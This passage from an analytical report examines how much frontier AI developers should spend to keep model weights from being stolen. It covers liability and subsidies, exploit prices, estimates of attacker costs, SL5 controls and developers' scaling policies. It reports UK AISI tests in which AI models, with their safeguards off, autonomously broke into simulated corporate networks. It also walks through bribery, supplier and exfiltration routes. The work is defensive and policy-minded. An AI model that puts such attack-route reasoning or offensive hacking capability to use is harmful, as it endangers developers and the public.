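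*AI Security Priorities* makes the same case with more restraint. It notes that a US national security memorandum of October 2024 made protecting American AI from foreign intelligence services a top intelligence priority. It also explains that the market won't supply enough protection because each further layer of security costs a firm much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Several of the paper's contributors work for companies that sell related products or provide security services to AI developers, and they could profit if governments followed its advice. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The economic argument is sound regardless, but the conflict of interest is a reason to treat the contributors' view of the problem's size with caution.

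### Doubts about the size of the loss

Much of the strategic value is still only predicted. Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 would not have done much for China, and that theft of weights would matter only once models were far more powerful. Models have improved greatly since then, so his concession is weak evidence about today's models. His other prediction, that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, is hard to check because theft of know-how may leave no public trace.

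Uncertainty about whether a stolen model would matter strategically reduces the expected external loss but doesn't remove it. Suppose there is only a 10 per cent chance that it would matter, and that it would then do $450 billion of harm. The expected harm from a theft is $45 billion, and the best extra spending is $900 million. If the chance is 1 per cent, the best extra spending is $336 million, which is still well above the developer's private optimum of $216 million. Anyone defending the private optimum would have to argue that the expected external loss is close to zero.

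Ding and Dafoe give a better reason to doubt that a theft would shift the balance of power. They expect AI's main strategic benefit to come from its use throughout the economy, as with electricity, and previous such technologies took decades and many further inventions to spread. They also think that a military would struggle to keep a large lead in applications that build directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition. A thief who gets the weights in an afternoon still has to reorganise factories and armed forces around them. This argument is weaker for a model that can do harm without this reorganisation. For example, a group that wants to break into a power company needs only the model, some computing power and a few competent people.

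The external loss should also exclude harm that a thief could have done with a model anyone can download, because the theft did not cause it. If open models already made 80 per cent of the $45 billion loss possible, the external loss from the theft would be $9 billion and the best extra spending would be $429 million, about half of the earlier figure but still twice the private optimum. The reduction would be smaller for an unreleased model with a dangerous skill that open models lack.

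The answer also depends on which country is counting the losses. A technological lead that passes from the United States to China is a loss to one and a gain to the other, whereas a power cut caused by a stolen model is a loss to almost everyone. Suppose $25 billion of the $45 billion is lost American advantage and the other $20 billion is damage from misuse. The US government would count both. Someone who counted only the damage would arrive at $607 million in extra spending. Much of the argument for spending more on security therefore holds even for a reader with no stake in American leadership.

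The most radical objection is that better security could do harm. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extreme cases. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain a profit or a military advantage from training one, so hardly anyone would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, whoever first built human-level AI could dominate everyone else, so companies and states would have a strong reason to race. Small improvements in security would move the world from the first case towards the second.

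The post's author admits being puzzled that OpenAI raised $40 billion, since by this reasoning investors should refuse to fund developers whose models foreign governments can steal. One explanation is that a state's secret use of a stolen model barely affects investors' returns. If so, preventing the theft would barely raise those returns and would therefore give companies little extra reason to race. The objection applies more strongly to governments, which may want a model for the advantage it gives them over other states and would lose that advantage if rivals copied it.

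Aschenbrenner expects security to have the opposite effect. He argues that a lead of one or two years would give the leading country time to make its systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would force both sides to rush. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a leader with a secure advantage would slow down, and nothing obliges it to. *Hot Take* leaves misuse out of its argument and accepts that people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger case for security. The objection is therefore a reason to give less weight to the loss of a national lead, but a poor reason to ignore the damage that criminals or terrorists could do.

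### Who should pay the difference

In the example, moving from the private optimum to the public one costs the developer $684 million and reduces its own expected loss by only $216 million. This leaves the developer $468 million worse off, while other people's expected loss falls by $1.95 billion. The developer therefore has no financial reason to buy the extra security, even though the total benefit clearly exceeds the cost.

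**Liability** would give a developer a reason to spend more on security without an official having to set the budget. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would choose to spend $900 million. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that liability suits AI better than a tax on risk would, because courts should often be able to trace harm to a particular system and its developer. Tracing is much harder after a theft by a state, which has every reason to hide the theft and how it uses the model. A country whose lead has shrunk also has no obvious claim for damages. Liability would therefore cover some of the external loss from misuse and probably none of the strategic loss.

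The form of liability matters when a developer can't pay for all the harm. Under strict liability, a developer pays however careful it was, so one worth $20 billion would spend $532 million on extra security. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires $900 million of extra security. If the developer complies, its spending and its own remaining expected loss total $1 billion. If it doesn't, its best choice is still to spend $532 million, which leaves an expected loss of $632 million and a total cost of about $1.16 billion. It will therefore comply, as will any developer worth more than about $15 billion, even though a theft would do $50 billion of harm.

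A negligence rule works this well only if a court knows how much care to require and can tell whether the developer took it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, lists the need to prove negligence as one of the two main shortcomings of current US law. Negligence in security spending would be especially hard to prove because there is no agreed standard and the details are kept secret.

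Two other proposals address the limit on what one company can pay. Shavell analyses a minimum asset requirement, under which only companies with enough money to pay for the harm could carry on the activity. This would stop small laboratories from holding very dangerous weights, but would also protect the largest developers from new competitors. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that exceeds what the responsible company can pay. Its model is the US system in which insurers cover the claims against an insurer that fails. Developers would then have a reason to press one another for better security. A careful company might reasonably object to paying for a careless one, particularly if it had no power to inspect that company.

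**A mandate** requires every developer above some level of capability to meet the same security standard, so nobody has to wait for a theft and then prove who caused what. Another article in Lawfare concludes that governments should probably prefer regulation to liability for the most capable AI if they had to choose, but that liability can fill the gap until regulations exist and support them afterwards.

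A mandate also removes the competitive disadvantage of adopting strict security alone. Aschenbrenner calls lab security a tragedy of the commons, because a developer that alone accepts rules slowing its research by 10 per cent falls behind its rivals. If all American developers accept the rules, none falls behind the others, and the country keeps 90 per cent of its pace and a lead that nobody can simply copy. American developers would still lose speed relative to foreign developers who face no such rules, so his argument requires the protected lead to be worth more than the lost speed.

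Regulators can also protect the wrong things. In 1986 the US government declared the whole machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports. Ding and Dafoe point out that many of the tools were standard products made in several countries, and that the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain who were reducing America's dependence on Japan. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to demand security that can withstand state attackers for every large model, including those that open models already match. A narrower rule would cover unreleased models, dangerous specialised versions and the few insights that rivals lack.

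**A subsidy** moves the cost to taxpayers, who receive most of the benefit. How much they would pay depends heavily on its design. If the state paid a fixed share of the developer's security spending, that share would have to be 90 per cent for the developer to choose to spend $900 million, because 90 per cent of the loss falls on others. Taxpayers would pay $810 million and the developer $90 million, less than half of what it would have spent without the subsidy. A grant paid only after the developer reached the required protection could cost as little as $468 million, but the state would have to verify the protection and know the developer's costs well enough to resist an inflated bid.

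One argument against any subsidy is that it would be unfair, because the developer creates the hazard by training the model and keeps the profits. On the other hand, states don't usually expect private companies to pay for their own defense against foreign intelligence services. A shipping line pays for locks on its containers but relies on the navy to deal with hostile warships. *AI Security Priorities* suggests ways to split the cost, including shared secure facilities, tax relief, and government contracts reserved for developers with verified security. It also warns against leaving companies with a disproportionate share of the cost of measures that mainly protect the nation.

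The state can contribute more than money. Companies cannot buy classified intelligence about who is targeting them, the legal power to investigate staff as thoroughly as a security clearance does, or test attacks by agencies that use the same methods as a hostile state. Aschenbrenner reports one security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal the weights if that were its top priority. This is an anonymous opinion, but *AI Security Priorities* similarly says that private investment could reach SL4 in two to three years, while SL5 would need government support.

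A sensible division would therefore make large developers pay for protection up to about SL4, under a common mandate backed by liability, and have the state supply the intelligence, vetting and testing that they can't buy. A developer with revenue of $65 billion can afford an extra $900 million, and a subsidy would mostly benefit its shareholders. A developer with revenue of $1 billion could not pay that much for long. The government will have to pay for much of the protection if it wants such a company to hold weights of this kind. Otherwise the company should not train the model until it can afford to guard it.

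## Can a state attacker's cost be measured?

A rule that developers must withstand OC4 attackers can be enforced only if someone can tell how hard the developers' weights are to steal. The attacker's cost would be a natural measure, but intelligence services don't publish what their operations cost, so outsiders have to estimate it from the prices software flaws sell for, the results of test attacks and expert opinion.

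### What exploit prices show

An exploit uses a software flaw to get into a device. According to 9to5Mac, brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and usually resell them to government agencies or their contractors. Software makers run bug bounties, which pay rewards for reported flaws, similar to those rewards Schechter proposed. The prices below come from ForkLog, SecurityWeek, Schneier's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026).

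| Who names the price | For what | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense, a broker, 2026 | iPhone exploit that needs no click from the owner | Up to $7 million |
| Crowdfense, 2026 | The same for Android | Up to $5 million |
| Operation Zero, a Russian broker, older offer | Full set of exploits for either kind of phone | Up to $20 million |
| Apple, 2025 | Bounty for an iPhone exploit that needs no click | Up to $2 million |
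| Google, 2022 | Bounty for a set of five Android flaws | $605,000 |
| Anonymous seller, April 2026 | Claimed set of iPhone exploits | $17,000, or from $900 without exclusive rights |

Only Google's figure is a completed payment. The brokers' figures are advertised maximums. Crowdfense's top iPhone price is the same as in an earlier list that 9to5Mac reported, so either the market price hasn't changed or the company hasn't needed to update its advertised one. The anonymous seller offers something that sounds similar for about 1/400 of Crowdfense's maximum, but nobody has publicly verified the offer, and it may be a fraud.

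Brokers pay more for flaws than software makers do, partly because brokers' customers want the flaws to stay secret and usable. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence that a product is hard to break into, since a researcher who found a flaw might have sold it to a broker instead.

Prices also differ because they are for different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes a defect, a basic means of exploiting it, a working chain of exploits, and lasting access to a target. A phone exploit might let a spy overhear a researcher discussing a training method, but it wouldn't by itself copy terabytes of weights from a guarded server. The price lists help estimate what a criminal would pay for one step of an attack, but they don't give the cost of the whole attack.

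### Hired testers and expert scores

A developer can learn more about its own systems by paying a team to attack them. Suppose five testers work for 60 days at $2,000 a day each, for a total of $600,000. If they reach the weights, an equally skilled attacker could probably do so for $600,000 or less. If they fail, attackers like them would probably have to spend more, but a stronger team might still get in for less.

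An OC4 operation, with 100 people working for a year, would have about 80 times as much labour as the testers. It could also do things that testers can't legally do, such as threatening a researcher's family. So if testers break in, that proves the defence is inadequate, but their failure is much weaker evidence that it is adequate, because they haven't tried most of what a state could do.

Experts can estimate how feasible an attack is even when testers can't try it. RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer and asked experts to score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. These scores help a developer decide which defences it needs only against states.

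The scores are hard to convert into costs. They apply to attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. Each score also combines several questions, including whether the weakness exists and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk of using it, so a 4 could mean that an attack is cheap, or that it is expensive but a state would be willing to pay.

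As with the security levels, the experts agreed least about the strongest attackers. They also agreed less about spying, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers than about ordinary hacking. The published scores are rough averages that hide much of this disagreement.

### The cost of one more operation

Even a perfect estimate of an attack's full cost could be the wrong figure for a state, because the marginal cost, the extra cost of one more operation, can be far lower. RAND gives the example of an analyst who estimates that a certain exploit for the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state may already have one, and it also has trained staff and access to networks that it broke into for other reasons.

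RAND's figures give an idea of the resources states already have. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. In 2020 the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations and another $2.6 billion to training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million, though RAND doesn't give the year. The director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. If so, an OC4 team of 100 would be less than 0.1% of them.

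Dividing $3.7 billion by 231 gives $16 million per operation, but this average is a poor guide to the cost of the next one. The two figures are nine years apart and may cover different agencies. The United States would also have spent much of the money whether or not it attacked any particular target.

A hypothetical case shows how widely the possible answers differ. A state spends $100 million on a capability it can use against 50 targets, and each use costs another $500,000 in staff and equipment.

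| What the estimate includes | Cost of attacking one developer |
|---|---|
| The whole capability and one use | $100.5 million |
| A fiftieth of the capability and one use | $2.5 million |
| One more use | $0.5 million |

Each of the three figures is correct for a different purpose. The first applies to a state that would build the capability only to attack this developer. The second is an average, useful for planning a budget. Once the capability exists, only the third matters, as long as using the capability doesn't put it at risk. The same was true of the $50 million tool in the earlier discussion of deterrence. The choice of figure matters to a developer that wants to deter the state. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of an attempt from $10 million to $0.5 million would raise the cost of deterrence from $9.9 billion to about $200 billion.

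The marginal cost of an attack is higher if it might expose the tool. Suppose a replacement would cost the state $100 million. If each use has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the tool, the expected replacement cost is $2 million, which brings the total cost of one more use to $2.5 million. If a developer detects intruders well enough to raise that chance to 20 per cent, the total rises to $20.5 million. RAND's objection is therefore strongest for developers that rarely notice attacks and for tools that a state can easily replace.

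There is good evidence that attackers reuse tools. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* describes a set of iPhone exploits that Google's researchers found in separate campaigns by several surveillance companies and suspected state-backed groups, against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Anyone who assumed that an attack in one of those countries cost as much as developing the exploits would have greatly overestimated the attacker's cost.

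### The cheapest way in

An attacker can choose the cheapest route, so the benefit of improving one defence depends on what the other routes cost. In the table, which uses invented costs, the developer first strengthens its network and then makes it harder for a single administrator to copy the weights.

| Route | At first | After network improvements | After staff controls as well |
|---|---|---|---|
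| Break in through software | $8 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Bribe an administrator | $3 million | $3 million | $25 million |
| Go through a supplier | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost to compromise | $3 million | $3 million | $5 million |

The network improvements make the software route more than seven times as expensive but leave the cost to compromise unchanged. Staff controls raise that cost by only $2 million because the supplier then becomes the cheapest route. Better network security still helps against attackers who have no one to bribe, and it may be necessary before other measures can work. But exploit prices alone would make this developer look far safer than it is.

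Bribe prices aren't published, and a typical price wouldn't mean much because some employees would refuse any sum and report the approach, while someone with a grievance might help for nothing. RAND also lists extortion and planting a job candidate, both of which may cost a state very little money.

A developer can make bribery less reliable without knowing its price. If one administrator in five would accept a bribe and the others would report it, a theft that needs one administrator's help succeeds 20 per cent of the time. A theft that needs two succeeds 4 per cent of the time if they decide independently.

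Ordinary incidents also suggest that attackers prefer easy routes. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, a UK government review found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account. Most of those attackers were probably not states pursuing a top priority, but a state has no reason to use an expensive exploit when a stolen password would work.

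A state with no easy route of attack left may develop a new one. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a theoretical model of attacks on future mobile networks, shows why better defences can encourage this. Suppose known routes are worth $64 million to a state, after the cost of using them. A new route would be worth $100 million but cost $60 million to develop, leaving $40 million, so the state uses the known ones. If better defences reduce the value of the known routes to $16 million, the state will develop the new one. The defences were still useful, because the state is $24 million worse off, but the developer now faces an attack it has never tested against.

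### How AI changes the attacker's cost

AI is making some routes much cheaper. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this by letting AI models attack simulated company networks. The first network in the table, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy had much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete successes | Cost per run |
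|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | About $80 for the best run |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not given |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

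The April and May success rates come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The $80 figure comes from AISI's research paper, which Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* summarises. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of successful runs for the December results. One further GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated fault.

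AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which is $3,000 of labour at $150 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra got through the better-defended network for about an eighteenth of that, and its fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

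The $168 paid for computing during one stage of an attack, so it doesn't show that a state could steal an AI developer's weights for that amount. It didn't cover getting into the network from outside, avoiding a security team or removing a very large file unnoticed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran without the safeguards that normally block such requests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no human or AI security team was responding to the attack and that one important Windows protection was off. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended.

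The success rates are also less certain than they look, because a model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still succeed in all 12 runs about once in 20 such tests. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI considers the results a conservative estimate of what the models can do.

The cost of computing would hardly matter to a state, even if attacks rarely succeeded. If one run in 1,000 worked, the expected cost of a success would be $168,000. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents change the economics of attacks because they can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. This helps a criminal who will accept any victim more than it helps a state that wants one company's weights, because hundreds of failed attempts on the same network would probably attract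 attention.

Harder targets can still raise the cost of computing steeply. In tests of separate hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the computing budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling added 5 points, going from 20 to 60 per cent would take eight doublings and cost 256 times as much. AISI's average cost of about $10 per run would then rise to only about $2,560.

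Cheaper hacking lowers the cost to compromise only if it makes software the cheapest route. In the last column of the earlier table, the cost of the software route could fall from $60 million to $6 million without changing the cost to compromise, because going through the supplier costs $5 million. If the software route fell to $1 million, so would the cost to compromise. AI may also make the supplier cheaper to attack, but it has less effect on the cost of placing a spy on the staff.

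### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a US government contest in which AI found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61 per cent. An attacker whose AI found the same flaws could have used 77 of every 100 before the repairs and 16 afterwards. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

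AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also expects AI to help defenders detect and respond to attacks. This could matter more than finding flaws, because Zero Energy had no security team and a higher chance of detection makes a state's best tools more costly to use. A large AI developer is well placed to benefit because it can run its newest models on its own code before outsiders can use them.

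Defenders may lose part of their advantage. In the theoretical model in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers can use AI to weaken a defender's AI tools, and they gain more from investing in this when the defender relies more on those tools. Defenders also have to install repairs, which can be slow on old equipment. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that recent attackers used free AI tools to exploit simple weaknesses that organisations had neglected for years.

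Whether AI raises or lowers the cost of stealing weights therefore depends on how quickly the developer acts. AI could raise the cost if the developer continually tests and repairs its systems, but will almost certainly lower it if the developer relies on last year's assessment.

### What the measure can still do

A single dollar figure for a state attacker's cost isn't credible. A range shows the uncertainty, but in the example it runs from $0.5 million to $100.5 million, which is too wide to base a budget on. Ranges are more useful for estimating criminals' costs, because criminals have to buy or build more of what they use than states do.

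Ranking attacks by difficulty takes less information than estimating their costs. A developer may not know whether bribery would cost a state $1 million or $5 million, but it may have good reason to think that bribery is easier than breaking into its servers. It should then improve its staff controls first. A ranking of different developers is fair only if comparable teams attack each one with the same time, money and starting access.

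The most useful measure of an attacker's cost for a regulator or insurer is a tested minimum. For example, a developer could report that ten experienced testers with $2 million, an ordinary employee's account and the best AI models without safeguards had failed to reach the weights in three months. This would rule out many weaker attackers, though it wouldn't prove that an OC4 operation would fail. If the testers succeeded, the developer could no longer credibly claim SL4.

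Such a result soon goes out of date. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models have improved faster. At that rate, task length grows about 1.6-fold in three months and sixfold in a year. Zero Energy took five months to build and was beaten the first time AISI used it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and expects openly downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking abilities during 2027.

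Developers should therefore repeat tests of their software defences about every three months, and whenever a much more capable model appears. An update to an existing model can also justify a new test, since Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones doubled between April and May. If each test takes three months, testing will be continuous, so a large developer needs a permanent team of attackers. The cost of bribery or a physical break-in probably changes more slowly, so a yearly review may be enough unless the developer changes its staff controls, buildings or suppliers.

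## Does more spending produce more security?

Every budget measure relies on the assumption that spending more on security makes a developer harder to steal from. It ought to, since a permanent red team, better staff controls and safer buildings all cost money. But a spending ratio is useful only if the money buys protection. The Gordon-Loeb formula can't be used to set a budget until someone chooses a breach function, which describes how spending reduces the chance of a breach, and AI developers have little data for choosing one.

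The record of large budgets is mixed. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage points out that states have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years guarding nuclear weapons, and that terrorists have never used one. But Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, reports that an engineer left Google, which many people consider a leader in security, with more than 500 documents about chip design. These are single cases, and a developer can't use them to estimate how much protection another million dollars would buy.

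Spending and security are only loosely connected, partly because some strong protections are cheap but very inconvenient. Suppose a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, each stored in two bytes, making a two-terabyte file. A thief who controls a server with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection to the outside could send out the whole file in 27 minutes. If the developer spent $20 million a year on analysts to watch that connection, they would have 27 minutes to notice the theft. If it instead installed hardware that limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, the same theft would take 185 days.

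The hardware is probably cheap, but a limit of one megabit a second allows only about 20,000 words of text a second. That is enough for 400 AI agents writing 50 words a second each, but a large developer might want to run many thousands. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft SL5 standard includes such a limit, suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected area. Researchers would then have to study that reasoning inside the area. The limit would barely change the security budget, but it would slow research and make the weights much harder to steal over a network.

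### Starting from the attacker

A developer can name the attacker it wants to stop, work out what would have to be true for that attacker to fail, check whether those things are true, and then add up the cost. This way, it doesn't have to guess what a given budget will achieve.

For example, a developer might decide that its next model must withstand OC4 operations. It could require that no employee can copy the weights without a second person's involvement, that no network connection can send them out in less than 100 days, and that a skilled team with inside access fails to reach them in three months. For the two-terabyte model, the second requirement means limiting outgoing data to about 1.9 megabits a second. Engineers can estimate the cost of meeting these requirements and look for cheaper ways to do it, which they can't do with an instruction to spend 0.7 per cent of revenue.

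A developer that can't afford the total has to delay the model, find someone to share the cost, or openly accept a weaker standard. The method doesn't show whether the protection is worth its price, so someone still has to compare the cost with the losses the protection would prevent, including losses to people other than the developer. The method also depends on tests that can prove a defence inadequate, but passing them doesn't fully prove that the defence is adequate against a state.

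### Attackers in developers' own policies

Anthropic has defined its security standards in this way for some time. In 2025 its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standard was meant to leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", as quoted by the newsletter ailabwatch. State programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten non-state groups with similar resources. The next standard, ASL-4, was supposed to stop theft by state-level attackers, but Anthropic had not yet specified it, and neither standard named a sum of money.

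Which attackers a security standard covers can matter as much as the budget. In March 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from its ASL-3 standard were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Six weeks later, it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical risks came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted access, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft. Stein-Perlman, who writes ailabwatch, suspects that the company couldn't meet the old standard in time. He also points out that if an insider can steal the weights, so can anyone who hacks that insider's account. Whatever the reason for the change, it made the standard easier to meet, and nobody could have learned that from spending figures.

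Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, changed the status of these standards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 2026 separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

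| What the model can do | Whom security should stop, if the whole industry acts | What Anthropic plans to do regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Well-resourced groups; roughly SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
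| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Leading states and malicious insiders, up to the chief executive; roughly SL4 | Research new forms of security and log all critical development work |

Anthropic still describes the attackers, which it now prefers to listing controls because it found fixed lists for future models too rigid. But it doesn't commit to SL4 unless it has a clear lead or its competitors also have strong protections. Even then, it requires a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, which would probably take SL4. The security level in the last row also doesn't match the threat. SL4 should stop most ordinary state operations, but a leading state would mount a top-priority operation against a model that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues name protecting a developer close to fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5.

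A flexible standard is also easier to satisfy on paper. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The policy does require some outside review if a model crosses the research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must then see the fuller version and publish an assessment, which can criticise the company's decision but not overrule it.

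Other developers have used attacker-based standards less consistently. In the frameworks that ailabwatch reviewed in 2025, Google DeepMind recommended levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on a model's capabilities, but stressed that these were only recommendations. OpenAI listed sensible security practices for its "High" standard without naming the attackers they should stop. All three companies reserved the right to reduce protections or not adopt them if competitors did not do the same. The policies are therefore more useful as examples of how to write a requirement than as evidence of whether developers will meet it.

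### What other industries learned

Rules in other dangerous industries deal with this problem by giving someone outside the company the power to check its security and punish failures. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries that include nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Public agencies or industry groups created these systems because they believed the market alone would not lead companies to protect themselves well enough.

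This RAND study found four elements that such a system needs:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run it
- security requirements that companies can understand and follow
- ways to verify compliance, such as audits and compulsory reports
- ways to enforce it, such as fines or the loss of a licence or other benefit

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. An AI developer's voluntary policy usually has the second element and parts of the third, but it lacks an outside body that could make the company act.

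Mitch and colleagues also recommend consulting the affected companies and matching requirements to each company's risk and capacity to comply. For AI, these two criteria can conflict. A laboratory with 50 staff and very dangerous model weights has a high risk but little capacity. If the regulator relaxed the rules for that laboratory because it was small, thieves would target it.

The study compares four ways to apply these lessons to AI:

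| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation needed to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about systems that don't exist yet, but the reasoning behind them is convincing. A company can give up federal contracts if the conditions are too strict, and an industry body has to keep its standards mild enough for members to join. Mitch and colleagues think the first approach has the greatest potential to protect against states. It would cover every developer of high-risk models and include government break-in tests, and its penalties could include suspending a company's operations. Thiergart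 suggests adding rewards for developers that reach a given level, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules.

Even a company that passes every compliance audit can be easy to steal from if the requirements are wrong, and existing requirements don't fit AI well. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training. NIST, the US standards agency, didn't publish the first draft of its own gap analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, until July 2026.

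### What SL5 would require

The most detailed attempt to write requirements for defending against the strongest attackers comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from leading AI developers. It wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The June 2026 edition of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues contains 43 controls in ten families, which add to a catalogue that the US government already uses. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, and a complete standard would include many more.

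Under the draft, everyone who works on the protected models uses a network with no outside connection. This network contains smaller ones, called "weight enclaves", for the machines that hold or run the weights. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and only tested and digitally signed code can run there. If a developer needs to move more data out than the enclave's limit allows, staff must carry it on encrypted disks. That could prevent developers from training one model across several distant data centres, which they may want to do when no single site has enough power.

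The rooms resemble those in which governments handle secret intelligence. They have soundproofed walls, radio shielding and double doors that admit people one at a time, and nobody may bring in a wireless device. The chips must be able to keep data encrypted even from the computer they are installed in. Current commercial chips do this only partly. Staff are vetted to one of five levels. Only those at the highest level may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present.

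Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks can ever be good enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state. No reliable method exists for spotting training data that an attacker has tampered with. A developer could pay for all 43 controls and still have these weaknesses.

RAND offers a narrower design that avoids some of them. Its secure inference data centres would only run finished models, so they would need no training data and little contact with researchers. Devices called data diodes would let information through in only one direction, and the most important components would have mathematical proofs that they behave as intended. RAND believes that developers could build such a centre today with proven technology. It recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot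 projects, because the restrictions would be too severe for most customers. A thief could also steal a model from wherever it was trained, before it reaches the centre.

Published cost estimates are scarce. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo thinks building full-scale SL5 facilities would take tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't break the figure down. Much of it could be the ordinary cost of a large data centre, since Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Security might account for a small part of the total or most of it. No itemised estimate for a single developer appears to be public, so nobody can yet say what share of revenue or compute spending SL5 would take.

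### Why late spending buys less

Money can't make up for a late start on some of these measures. A chip's security features take years to develop and have to be in the design before production begins. A developer that asks for them after the chips go on sale must wait for a later generation, whatever it offers to pay. The same applies to shielding and walls. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security is simpler and cheaper to build in from the start, and that some features can't be added later.

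Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late, for any reason, costs more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, the same delay would cost a one-gigawatt site over $5 billion. A developer that discovered near the end of construction that its building couldn't meet SL5 would therefore be under great pressure to open it anyway.

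Vetting staff takes time too. A company first needs people who can carry out the investigations, legal advice on what it may ask, and a way to keep checking employees afterwards. If it needs 200 people vetted to the highest level and can vet ten a month, vetting them all will take 20 months. It could hire more investigators, but they would need vetting as well.

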